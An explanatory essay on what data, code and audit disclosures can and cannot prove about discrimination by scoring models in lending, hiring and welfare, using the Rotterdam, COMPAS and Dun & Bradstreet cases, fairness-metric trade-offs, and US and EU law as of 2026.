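# What disclosure and audits can and cannot show about whether an AI system discriminates

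## What developers disclose, and how a model comes out of it

Banks, employers and public agencies use computer models to score people on how likely they are to repay a loan, do well in a job, or have broken welfare rules. Discrimination law applies to decisions based on these scores, just as it applies to decisions people make on their own. It forbids treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. In many settings it also forbids disparate impact, where a practice burdens one group more than others without justification, even if unintentionally. A developer who wants to convince others that a model complies can give the public or an auditor the training data, the code, the settings with which training began, the documentation, or the model itself.

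Suppose a lender publishes the loan records it used to train its model, the source code (the human-readable program) and the random seed, a number the computer uses to generate the chance choices in training. It also publishes a letter from an outside auditor who found nothing wrong, and states that the model does not discriminate. An applicant the lender has just refused downloads everything. She can now learn a good deal about how the lender says it builds models, but she does not yet know what rule it used to refuse her.

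In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK in the court papers, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The firm later gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally in that score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Viennese court hearing her case saw clear indications that the firm's information did not match the facts.

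### How training works

In an ordinary program, if a programmer writes a rule that the lender refuses anyone with an income below €20,000, a reader can find that line in the code. A program that learns has no such line, because it derives its rule from examples.

The examples are the training data. For a lender they are past borrowers, each described by income, length of employment, postcode and so on, and each with a label that records whether the person repaid. The training code supplies a formula with blanks in it. In logistic regression, one of the simplest formulas in use, the computer multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability of repayment:

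p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

The x's are the borrower's details. The w's and the constant b are the blanks, and training fills them in. The program starts from initial weights, often small random numbers, and computes p for a batch of past borrowers. It compares the results with the labels and sums up the mismatch in a single number, the loss. Then it shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

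new weight = old weight − η × (rate at which the loss rises with that weight)

The developer chooses η, the learning rate. The program repeats the step thousands or millions of times, until the loss stops falling. The trained model consists of the weights at that point and the short piece of code that applies them to new cases.

The starting conditions are everything else the run needs: the initial weights, the seed, the order of the examples, and settings such as η. They hardly matter for logistic regression, because its loss has one lowest point and any sensible run ends near it. A neural network stacks many such formulas in layers, and its loss has many low points. Two runs with different seeds can end at different low points, producing models that may be equally accurate but disagree about particular applicants.

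Other models are made of decision trees. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained and analyzed the model. The model used 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, and ran them through 500 decision trees. A tree is a series of questions (up to nine in Rotterdam's case) that ends in a number. Each tree corrects for the mistakes of the trees before it, and the model combines the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The training program chose the questions automatically, using the records of people whom the city had already investigated and labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud".

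Reading the program will not reveal the rule, because the rule also depends on the training data. Suppose one input to the formula is a flag that equals 1 for applicants from a certain district and 0 for everyone else. When the program is trained on one lender's records, the weight on the flag may come out near zero. Another lender's borrowers from the district may have defaulted more often, perhaps because that lender charged them higher rates, and the same program trained on its records may give the flag a weight of −1.5. That multiplies the estimated odds of repayment by e^−1.5, or about 0.22. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that the code of a learning system exposes the method of learning but not the decision rule that the data produced. The communications scholar Christian Sandvig, quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial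 Intelligence* (2026), suggests thinking of harmful discrimination as a product of an algorithm and its data together.

The training data alone do not determine the decision rule either. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, trained several kinds of model on the same 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, leaving sensitive traits out of the inputs. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the better-treated group, and US employment guidelines treat a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. For a marginalised ethnic and socio-economic group, the ratio was 0.67 with logistic regression and 0.58 with a neural network, which predicted defaults better. Reweighting the training examples raised the ratio to 0.85 and slightly reduced accuracy. Someone with only the applications could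 not have known which of these models the lender would end up with.

### Four links from disclosure to conclusion

The applicant has to accept four statements to conclude from the lender's files that its model does not discriminate, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Link | What she must accept | What bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The disclosure is true and complete | Records of where the data came from; an auditor's access to the originals |
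| 2 | The disclosed material produced this model | Data, code and starting conditions together, plus the finished weights for comparison |
| 3 | This model behaves as claimed | The trained model, or the chance to query it; test results |
| 4 | This model is the one in use | Evidence from the live system that ties its decisions to the examined model |

An argument that depends on all four statements is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each statement has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

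Publication does little to establish the first link, because a lender can leave out a second dataset, or the applications it discarded before training, even in good faith. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that fully checking the quality of training data often takes more access than current rules require. Most developers disclose far less than the imaginary lender. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 makers of large general-purpose models on openness. The average score was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 the year before, though the team had changed both the criteria and the list of companies. Training data was among the topics on which the companies disclosed least. These are not credit models, and the index scores companies on what they disclose without establishing that it is true.

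The seed matters for the second link because an outsider who has it, along with the data, code and settings, can train the model again and compare the copy with the original. The applicant in the example could not make this comparison because the lender has published no weights. Even with the weights, she might find that her copy doesn't match. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a language model built so that outsiders can audit its training, explains that training is ordinarily nondeterministic, so the same recipe may not produce exactly the same model unless the developer has used operations designed to be reproducible.

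The auditor's letter belongs to the third link, and its value depends on what the auditor tested and against which standard. A list of the model's inputs belongs there too. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, grants that disclosing the inputs would at least reveal whether a model uses race, sex or religion directly. It would not reveal whether the model relies on proxies, which are neutral-looking inputs, such as a postcode, that carry information about the trait. The list can also wrongly suggest discrimination, since a developer may include the trait to correct for biased data. What this evidence shows also depends on what the lender means by "discriminate", and the legal meaning is changing in US credit law. A federal rule effective from 21 July 2026 asserts that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit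 Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center.

None of the lender's files is evidence about the fourth link. This is a problem because Kroll and colleagues argue that the fourth link must be proved before the third: verifying an algorithm's properties is pointless if nobody can establish that the algorithm made the decision. Logs of what the system did are weak evidence, since whoever controls the computer can rewrite them. The problem in CK's case could be at either end of the chain. The explanation she received may have been false, or it may have accurately described a calculation other than the one behind the refusal.

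### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Kroll and colleagues argue from gaps like these that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Disclosure can also be insufficient outside machine learning. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, and systems that update themselves can make a disclosure obsolete before anyone has analysed it. When a process involves chance, even complete openness may not be enough. Their example is the lottery the US State Department uses to allot some immigrant visas. The rules are public, but the software appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would not repeat the first. A losing applicant who had the code, the inputs and the results could not tell an honest draw from one that an official had repeated until it produced the names they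 wanted.

On whether disclosure is necessary, they point to tools from cryptography. Before the draw, the Department could publish a commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, to its software and the applications, and let outsiders contribute to the random seed. It could then issue a zero-knowledge proof that running the sealed program on the sealed applications gives the announced winners. The proof would reveal nothing else, so applicants' names would stay private. However, the operator has to build this in from the start.

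Such a scheme ensures procedural regularity, which means that the operator decided every case by consistently applying an announced set of rules. Kroll and colleagues break this down into several conditions. The same rule decides each case, and the operator fixes and records it before knowing who its subjects will be. Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision. If the process uses random numbers, no interested party controls them.

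They acknowledge that a regular procedure can still apply a bad rule. A lender that fixes a rule in advance and applies it without exception satisfies every condition, even if the rule marks down everyone from one district. A lender with a good rule fails the conditions if a manager quietly overrides it for applicants with certain surnames. The same tools can establish some properties of the rule, such as that changing an applicant's recorded gender would never change the outcome. But someone must first state the property exactly, which is harder to do for non-discrimination in general.

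Bloch-Wehba, in the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, objects that if accountability means proof that the operator followed its rules, developers keep their discretion over what the rules are, along with a good deal of secrecy. The objection has force for a welfare agency, because citizens have a claim to argue about its rules. But publishing the code would not remove the need for proof, since the public would still need to know whether the agency runs the code it published.

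### The case for disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, make the fullest recent case for disclosure. They argue that it lets outsiders check compliance with the law, lets people challenge errors, and exposes bias. The last point is partly an argument from incentives, since the prospect of exposure gives decision-makers a reason to look for bias first. They treat those who run scoring systems as agents of the public with interests of their own, and so distrust the usual arguments for secrecy, which are that applicants will game the system, competitors will copy it, and nobody could understand it anyway. Some of these arguments are sound, and Kroll and colleagues rely on the first two. But disclosure can be partial. For example, a lender can publish its error rates for each group without revealing how to game the score, and a suspicious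 pattern can then trigger a demand for more disclosure.

The Rotterdam case is the best evidence that disclosure can expose discrimination. The city first released the training code, a list of variables and its own evaluations, then released the trained model over the following year. It refused to release the training data, but a file of charts it sent turned out to contain the actual records. With both the model and the data, reporters at Lighthouse Reports could run experiments. They made two copies of the records, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and ran both through the model. With every other entry unchanged, records marked female were 1.25 times as likely as those marked male to land in the high-risk group. When the reporters changed all the entries on Dutch proficiency, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to land there as fluent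 speakers. The reporters could not have calculated either number from the code alone. The code did include a script for testing whether the model singled out certain groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after its internal assessments found bias. The reporters lacked the fraud labels, so they could not compare the model's error rates for men and women. Their figures describe only the version used in 2020 and 2021, because the city retrained the model every year.

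Disclosure matters to an individual mostly as a means of contesting a decision, and a large set of files may be the wrong form for that. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The firm might meet this requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see. Such an explanation would let CK dispute her own score, but it could not show whether women, or people from her part of Vienna, fare worse than others, because that requires comparing many decisions.

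## Stating the claim precisely enough to check

Anyone comparing how a model treats women and men, or people from two parts of Vienna, has to decide what to count and how large a gap matters. The lender's statement that its model does not discriminate specifies neither. It could mean that the model does not use sex, that it approves equal shares of women and men, that it is wrong equally often about both, or that any remaining gap has a good business reason. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Unless the lender commits to one in advance, it can look at the results and choose whichever its model meets.

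Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law on job discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A model that deducts points for being a woman is a clear case of disparate treatment. An employer also commits disparate treatment by choosing a neutral-looking input, such as a postcode, to keep out Black applicants, even if the model never receives data on race.

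A disparate-impact claim does not require such a motive. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. As a condition of employment, the company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. Congress accepted the doctrine when it amended Title VII in 1991.

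### Five measures

Suppose the lender's model, f, approves or refuses each applicant, and that a and b are two groups. These are the measures that developers and auditors most often have in mind:

| Measure | Formula | In the lender's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | P(approved, given a) = P(approved, given b) | Equal shares of both groups get loans |
| Impact ratio | P(approved, given a) ÷ P(approved, given b), where b has the highest rate | How close the lender comes to equal shares |
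| Equal error rates | P(refused, given a and would repay) = P(refused, given b and would repay), and likewise for approving people who would default | Good payers run the same risk of refusal in both groups, and bad payers the same chance of approval |
| Equal precision | P(would default, given a and refused) = P(would default, given b and refused) | A refusal is equally likely to be right in both groups |
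| Counterfactual test | f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every set of other details x | Changing only the protected trait never changes the result |

Demographic parity and the impact ratio require only the decisions and each person's group. Error rates and precision also require each applicant's true outcome, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, nor does an employer learn how the people it did not hire would have performed. A claim of equal error rates therefore depends on an estimate for everyone the system turned away, and the developer should explain how it made that estimate.

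The impact ratio depends on which outcome is counted, which matters for welfare systems because being selected is unfavourable. In Rotterdam's high-risk group, the ratio between women and men was 1.25. At that ratio, if the model had flagged 10 percent of the men, it would have flagged 12.5 percent of the women. The ratio for not being flagged would then be 87.5 to 90, or 0.97, which looks harmless. A developer who quotes an impact ratio therefore has to say which outcome it counted.

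The counterfactual test comes closest to disparate treatment, and the Lighthouse reporters ran a version of it when they switched the sex on every record. But a model that never receives the trait passes automatically, whatever its other inputs. Changing only the trait also leaves the rest of the file unchanged, including the career break that made a woman's income history look unstable. A more ambitious test would use the whole file she would have had as a man. Constructing that file requires a theory of how sex affects careers and incomes, and people disagree about the theory.

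### Why one model cannot pass them all

In this example, two districts have 1,000 applicants each. Half the applicants in district A would default, as would 30 percent of those in district B. These rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple. In each district, the model refuses 80 percent of the applicants who would default, and 80 percent of the applicants it refuses would have defaulted.

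| | District A | District B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 |
| Rightly refused | 400 | 240 |
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 60 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| Good payers refused | 100/500 = 20% | 60/700 = 8.6% |
| Approved | 500 | 700 |

The lender can truthfully say that a refusal means the same thing in both districts, even though good payers in A are more than twice as likely to be refused as good payers in B. The impact ratio is 500/700, or 0.71, so the model also falls below the four-fifths threshold.

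The gap is a matter of arithmetic. Write p for the base rate (the share who would default), PPV for precision, and TPR for the true positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the model catches. Among N applicants the model rightly refuses TPR × p × N. These people make up a fraction PPV of all refusals, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful refusals. Dividing the wrongful refusals by the (1 − p) × N good payers gives the false positive rate:

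FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no wrongful refusals. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

The lender can shift the gap to another measure. It could lower the false positive rate in A to 8.6 percent and keep precision at 80 percent, but then it would catch only 34 percent of the defaulters there. Or it could build a more accurate model for A that still catches 400 defaulters but wrongly refuses only 43 good payers. Error rates would then match across the districts, but precision would be 90 percent in A and 80 percent in B, and the impact ratio would still be just under 0.8.

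Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose the scores are calibrated in both groups, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 default in each. The average score in each group then equals its base rate p. Suppose also that defaulters have the same average score y in both groups, and good payers the same average score x. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If p is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other, then x = 1 − y and x = 0.43 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The conditions can nearly be met if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, but either is rare in real lending and hiring data.

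These papers grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those with no new offence on record, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. On ProPublica's own figures, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants rated medium or high risk did reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and the formula shows that with a gap that large, a score can hardly have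 both equal precision and equal error rates.

The theorems do not establish which measure should take priority. Someone jailed because of a wrong score has good reason to care about false positives, while a judge acting on a score wants it to mean the same thing for everyone. The base rates are also questionable, because the county recorded only offences that led to an arrest or charge, and the police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. If they do, equal precision shows only that the score predicts recorded offences equally well for each group.

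### What a checkable claim has to fix

A developer has to declare other choices besides the measure. US employment practice has dealt with most of them since 1978 through the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, keeps the guidelines among its regulations. The 0.8 threshold for the impact ratio, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from these guidelines (EEOC, 2024). Federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact.

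That threshold has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are too small to rule out chance, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of women or minority applicants unusual. A reported ratio, whether 0.83 or 0.75, therefore does not by itself establish whether a developer's model is lawful. Because the result depends partly on who applies, a claim also has to name its population. The same model can produce different ratios for last year's applicants and this year's, or in two cities.

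The claim also needs to specify which groups it compares. The EEOC guidelines require employers to keep records by sex and by race or ethnic group, but do not mention combinations of the two. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply to an employer, which hires 60 of the Black men, 30 of the Black women, 30 of the white men and 60 of the white women. The employer has hired 45 percent of men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so the ratio of hiring rates is 1 both by sex and by race, even though it hired Black women at half the rate of white women.

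The unit of analysis is usually one job. Federal agencies look at the total selection process "for a job", and a vendor that pools many jobs into one figure can hide a bad ratio in one of them. A model that gives scores has no selection rate until the employer sets a cut-off, and moving the cut-off can change the ratio substantially. Under the guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not justify using it to rank people.

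Last, the claim has to be clear about whether it covers the model or the whole decision. If the total process for a job shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not examine its separate parts. This "bottom line" rule is a policy about which cases to pursue, and the Supreme Court refused to treat it as a defence in Connecticut v. Teal (1982). A state agency had given candidates for promotion a written test, which 54 percent of Black candidates and about 80 percent of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the white ones, and argued that this result defeated the complaint. The Court held that Title VII protects each person the test excluded, however well others in the group did later. A résumé-screening model plays the same role as the written test, so good hiring figures for the firm as a whole do not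 rule out a claim that the model discriminates. The EEOC's *Select Issues*, an earlier guidance document, applied the same kind of impact analysis to hiring software.

With all these choices made, a claim might be that, among everyone who applied for warehouse jobs at one site between January and June 2026, every combination of sex and race had a pass rate at least 80 percent as high as that of the most successful combination, with the model's cut-off set at 60 points. If this claim is false, an auditor can show it. The claim is much narrower than "our model does not discriminate", because it doesn't cover errors, the interviews that followed, or whether the score is relevant to warehouse work.

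### Is the criterion justified?

A gap between groups opens a disparate impact case but doesn't decide it. Title VII sets out three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel quotes. The person complaining must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

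Employers use validity studies to show that a test is job-related, and the EEOC guidelines accept several kinds. A study can show that scores correlate with later job performance, that the test samples the work (such as a typing test for typists), or that it measures a characteristic that matters for the job. The developer's accuracy figure for a learned model may not show any of these things. A model trained to imitate past hiring decisions can predict those decisions very well without predicting who does the job well.

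In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, gives an example from before the current wave of AI tools. A trucking company rejected women as drivers because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to the job. Many of the women had already done such work successfully. Burrows argues that disparate-impact doctrine gives employers one of their few legal incentives to check that an automated system works as advertised. This seems right, but an employer with no gap between groups has no such incentive, even if its test is useless.

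Under the EEOC guidelines, an employer with two procedures that are "substantially equally valid" should use the one with less adverse impact, and should look for such alternatives as part of any validity study. For a paper test, searching for a less discriminatory alternative meant commissioning another test, but a developer can train hundreds of models in an afternoon. Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity, so some of them will probably have less adverse impact. An auditor can check whether the developer looked for one if it kept the models it trained, with the accuracy and impact ratio of each.

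It is harder to say how much accuracy an employer or lender must give up. Alcarva's reweighted lending model gave up a little accuracy for a better ratio. It would count as an available alternative under a generous reading of "substantially equally valid", but not if an alternative must be exactly as effective. A developer that claims a less discriminatory alternative does not exist should state how much accuracy it was willing to lose.

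### Where US law stands in late 2026

The federal government now takes the strict view and goes well beyond it. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes as telling agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws so far as they include disparate impact liability. Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that the EEOC then closed its investigations that relied on disparate impact alone.

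On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its central argument is that nearly every hiring criterion affects some group more than others, so an employer that fears liability for the gap alone will start making decisions by race to close it. Its example is Ricci v. DeStefano, in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. To avoid that outcome, the office reads disparate-impact doctrine as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and sets three limits. First, an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. Second, the complainant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.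 Third, the complainant must also produce an alternative that works just as well, taking cost into account, and the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

Burrows replies that the law has only ever forbidden unjustified impact, and protects every race and both sexes alike, so it does not force employers to favour anyone. Burrows also objects to the opinion's reliance on Louisiana v. Callais, a recent Supreme Court case about drawing electoral districts by race. The finding of no intent in Griggs is another difficulty for the opinion. The office answers that there was at least a serious risk that Duke Power intended to discriminate, since it had segregated its jobs and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but a weaker guide to the Court's holding that good intent does not excuse a practice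 that creates barriers unrelated to the job.

The opinion also treats refusing an equally good alternative with less impact as a sign of intentional discrimination, but it says that taking a race-neutral step in order to alter the racial balance is itself intentional discrimination. A developer who compares a hundred models and picks the one with the best impact ratio could therefore seem to be doing something the opinion both encourages and forbids. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the memo can complicate employers' decisions on whether to keep testing for impact. If they stop, outsiders will have fewer figures to check.

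According to Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the opinion changes neither Title VII nor the right of private plaintiffs to sue. It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The agency is acting on it. By October 2026 it had sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's regulatory agenda also includes ending the EEO-1 report, the annual form on which employers give the make-up of their workforce. Without the guidelines, an employer could still calculate an impact ratio and a court could still consider it, but the 80 percent line would lose its official standing at the federal level.

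Several states have moved the other way. New York amended its human rights law in late 2025 to cover any practice that "actually or predictably results in a disparate impact", and Ogletree Deakins notes that the state recognises AI in employment decisions as a possible cause. Illinois added similar protection on 31 July 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 (Barnes & Thornburg, *The State of Employment Law*). Allen and Timko also count California and New Jersey, and say that some of these four states have formally adopted the Uniform Guidelines, which would keep the four-fifths rule in effect there regardless of federal policy. Jaworski and Bernstein (2026) report in *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers* that New Jersey's rule of December 2025 also covers lenders. Complying with the federal credit rule, which now leaves out disparate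 impact, is therefore not enough for a lender there. The state laws may themselves be challenged, because the executive order directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides them, according to HR Dive.

A claim that a model "complies with discrimination law" has to specify which law. An employer using a hiring model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.7 and a weak validity study could face no EEOC action and still lose a private suit in federal court or a case in Illinois.

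### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law has a concept similar to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination, which has not faced a comparable campaign against it. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are "appropriate and necessary". Other directives use nearly the same wording for sex and, at work, for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The Racial Equality Directive also applies to goods and services offered to the public, so it covers a phone contract like CK's.

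EU law has no four-fifths rule. The words "would put" allow a claim before anyone has statistics on actual results, and judges decide case by case whether a disadvantage is large enough. This makes EU law harder to turn into a single number that a developer can publish. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other side to show that there was none. In Europe the company has to show that its method was necessary, whereas under Title VII the worker has to prove that a better alternative exists.

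The Court of Justice applied these rules to a practice that differed by district in CHEZ (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had put the meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres up, out of reach, because of tampering, while meters elsewhere were at about 1.7 metres. The complainant ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the Court held that she could bring the claim. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but told it what to examine. The company would lose if it had a less restrictive way to protect its network. Even without one, it could lose if the high meters did too much harm to residents' interest in reading their own consumption.

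## Inspecting the training data

An examiner who knows what a developer is claiming can start with the examples the model learned from. Some groups may be missing, the labels may reflect past prejudice, and some inputs may stand in for a protected trait. The data can have all of these faults even if every entry is accurate.

### Missing people and misleading labels

The easiest fault to find is that a group has too few records, or none. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues explain in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (2017) why developers can overlook it. Developers usually test a model on records held back from the same collection, so if the collection leaves out recent immigrants, the test does too.

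A model can also be less accurate for a group even when the training data includes that group in the right proportion. Suppose 5 percent of a lender's borrowers belong to a minority whose members often do seasonal work, so gaps in employment do little to predict whether they will repay. A model that learns the majority's pattern might predict correctly for 90 percent of the majority but only 60 percent of the minority. Its overall accuracy would be 88.5 percent, and the developer could not detect the problem from that figure alone.

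Labels are harder to judge. In hiring data, the label is often a manager's past decision, so a model trained on it learns to imitate the manager's decisions, including any prejudice behind them. Barocas and colleagues also describe a medical model that recommended sending home pneumonia patients who had asthma, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records of people who needed further care.

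Fraud labels like Rotterdam's also depend on whom the city chooses to investigate. If a city investigated men at random but women only after a tip-off, the women in its data would have a higher fraud rate than the men, even if women in general cheated no more than men.

An examiner with the training data can compare the labels that managers gave to different groups. A gap may mean that the managers were prejudiced, or that the groups differed in some quality the job requires. To tell these apart, the examiner needs a measure that the managers did not produce, such as sales figures or error counts, but these exist only for the people who were hired.

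### Deleting the protected trait

Developers often delete the protected trait before training as a precaution. For example, an employer might have 1,000 past applicants, 500 men and 500 women, who were equally good at the job. Its managers considered only sex, hiring 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. The employer deletes the column for sex and trains a model on the one remaining input, whether the applicant has ever worked part-time.

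| | Never part-time | Part-time at some point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 450, of whom 270 hired | 50, of whom 30 hired |
| Women | 200, of whom 60 hired | 300, of whom 90 hired |
| Share hired | 330/650 = 51% | 120/350 = 34% |

The model gives a score of 0.34 to anyone who has worked part-time and 0.51 to everyone else. If the employer interviews people who score above 0.5, and the next 1,000 applicants resemble the last, it will interview 450 of the 500 men and 200 of the 500 women. The impact ratio is 40%/90%, or 0.44. Under the managers it was 0.5, so the model produces a wider gap than the decisions it was trained on, even though it was never given applicants' sex.

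The cut-off causes part of the disparity. The average score is 0.49 for men and 0.41 for women, a modest difference (a ratio of 0.83), but the cut-off at 0.5 turns each score into a yes or a no, which widens the gap.

Deleting the part-time column as well would solve the problem here, because nothing would be left to learn from. A real file has many more clues to an applicant's sex. Suppose five inputs are each 1.5 times as common among women as among men, and are unrelated to one another within each sex. If half of applicants are women, an applicant with all five is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely to be a woman as a man, which means an 88 percent probability of being a woman.

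Deleting the trait also makes the data harder to examine. Anyone who downloads the employer's file can see that the employer hired fewer people who had worked part-time, which might have a good explanation. They need to know each applicant's sex to see that part-time work is a proxy for it. Barocas and colleagues call it a paradox that most methods for making a model fair require the protected trait, which an organisation could also use to discriminate on purpose.

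EU data protection law is another obstacle because it restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin and religion. Since July 2026, an amendment has given more developers a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers may use it only when strictly necessary and must first consider less sensitive or synthetic data. The amendment does not require anyone to look for bias.

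### How much of the data an examiner needs

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* sorts disclosures about training data into levels. The last column of this table applies these levels to the hiring example.

| Level | What the developer reveals | What an examiner could learn about the employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | A description of the data, such as size, sources and processing | That it deleted a column, if the description mentions it |
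| 1b | A description of the supply chain, such as who collected and labelled the data | That the labels are managers' decisions |
| 2a | Yes-or-no answers on whether a given record is in the data | Whether one applicant's file is there |
| 2b | Part of the data | Estimates of how many women applied and how many the managers hired, if the sample is random and includes sex |
| 2c | All of the data | The exact figures, if the data include sex |

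To check whether the data are representative, an examiner needs a sufficiently large random sample (2b) or full access (2c). The examiner, not the developer, should draw the sample. How large it must be depends on what the examiner wants to know. If a group makes up 5 percent of the records, its share of a random sample of 1,000 will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of its true share. But the sample will contain only about 50 members of the group. If the employer hired half of them, the estimate of the group's hiring rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the sample can reveal only the largest gaps between that rate and other groups' rates.

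Even full access to the training data may not show whether the model discriminates. The same paper points out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Developers can compensate for flawed data by giving some records more weight, as Alcarva did with the loan applications. The hiring file above would pass a check for representation by sex, because it has equal numbers of men and women.

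The paper also identifies three gaps in laws on data disclosure. The specification gap is between a law's goal and the disclosures it requires. The enforcement gap is between the disclosures the law requires and those that are enforced or checked for accuracy. The outcome (or impact) gap is between accurate disclosure and a change in developers' behavior.

### California's summaries

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of labels, whether the developer cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The full list is in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. None of the topics covers the demographic make-up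 of the people in the data or how the labels were chosen. All 12 belong to level 1, so an examiner could not use them to check whether the data is representative.

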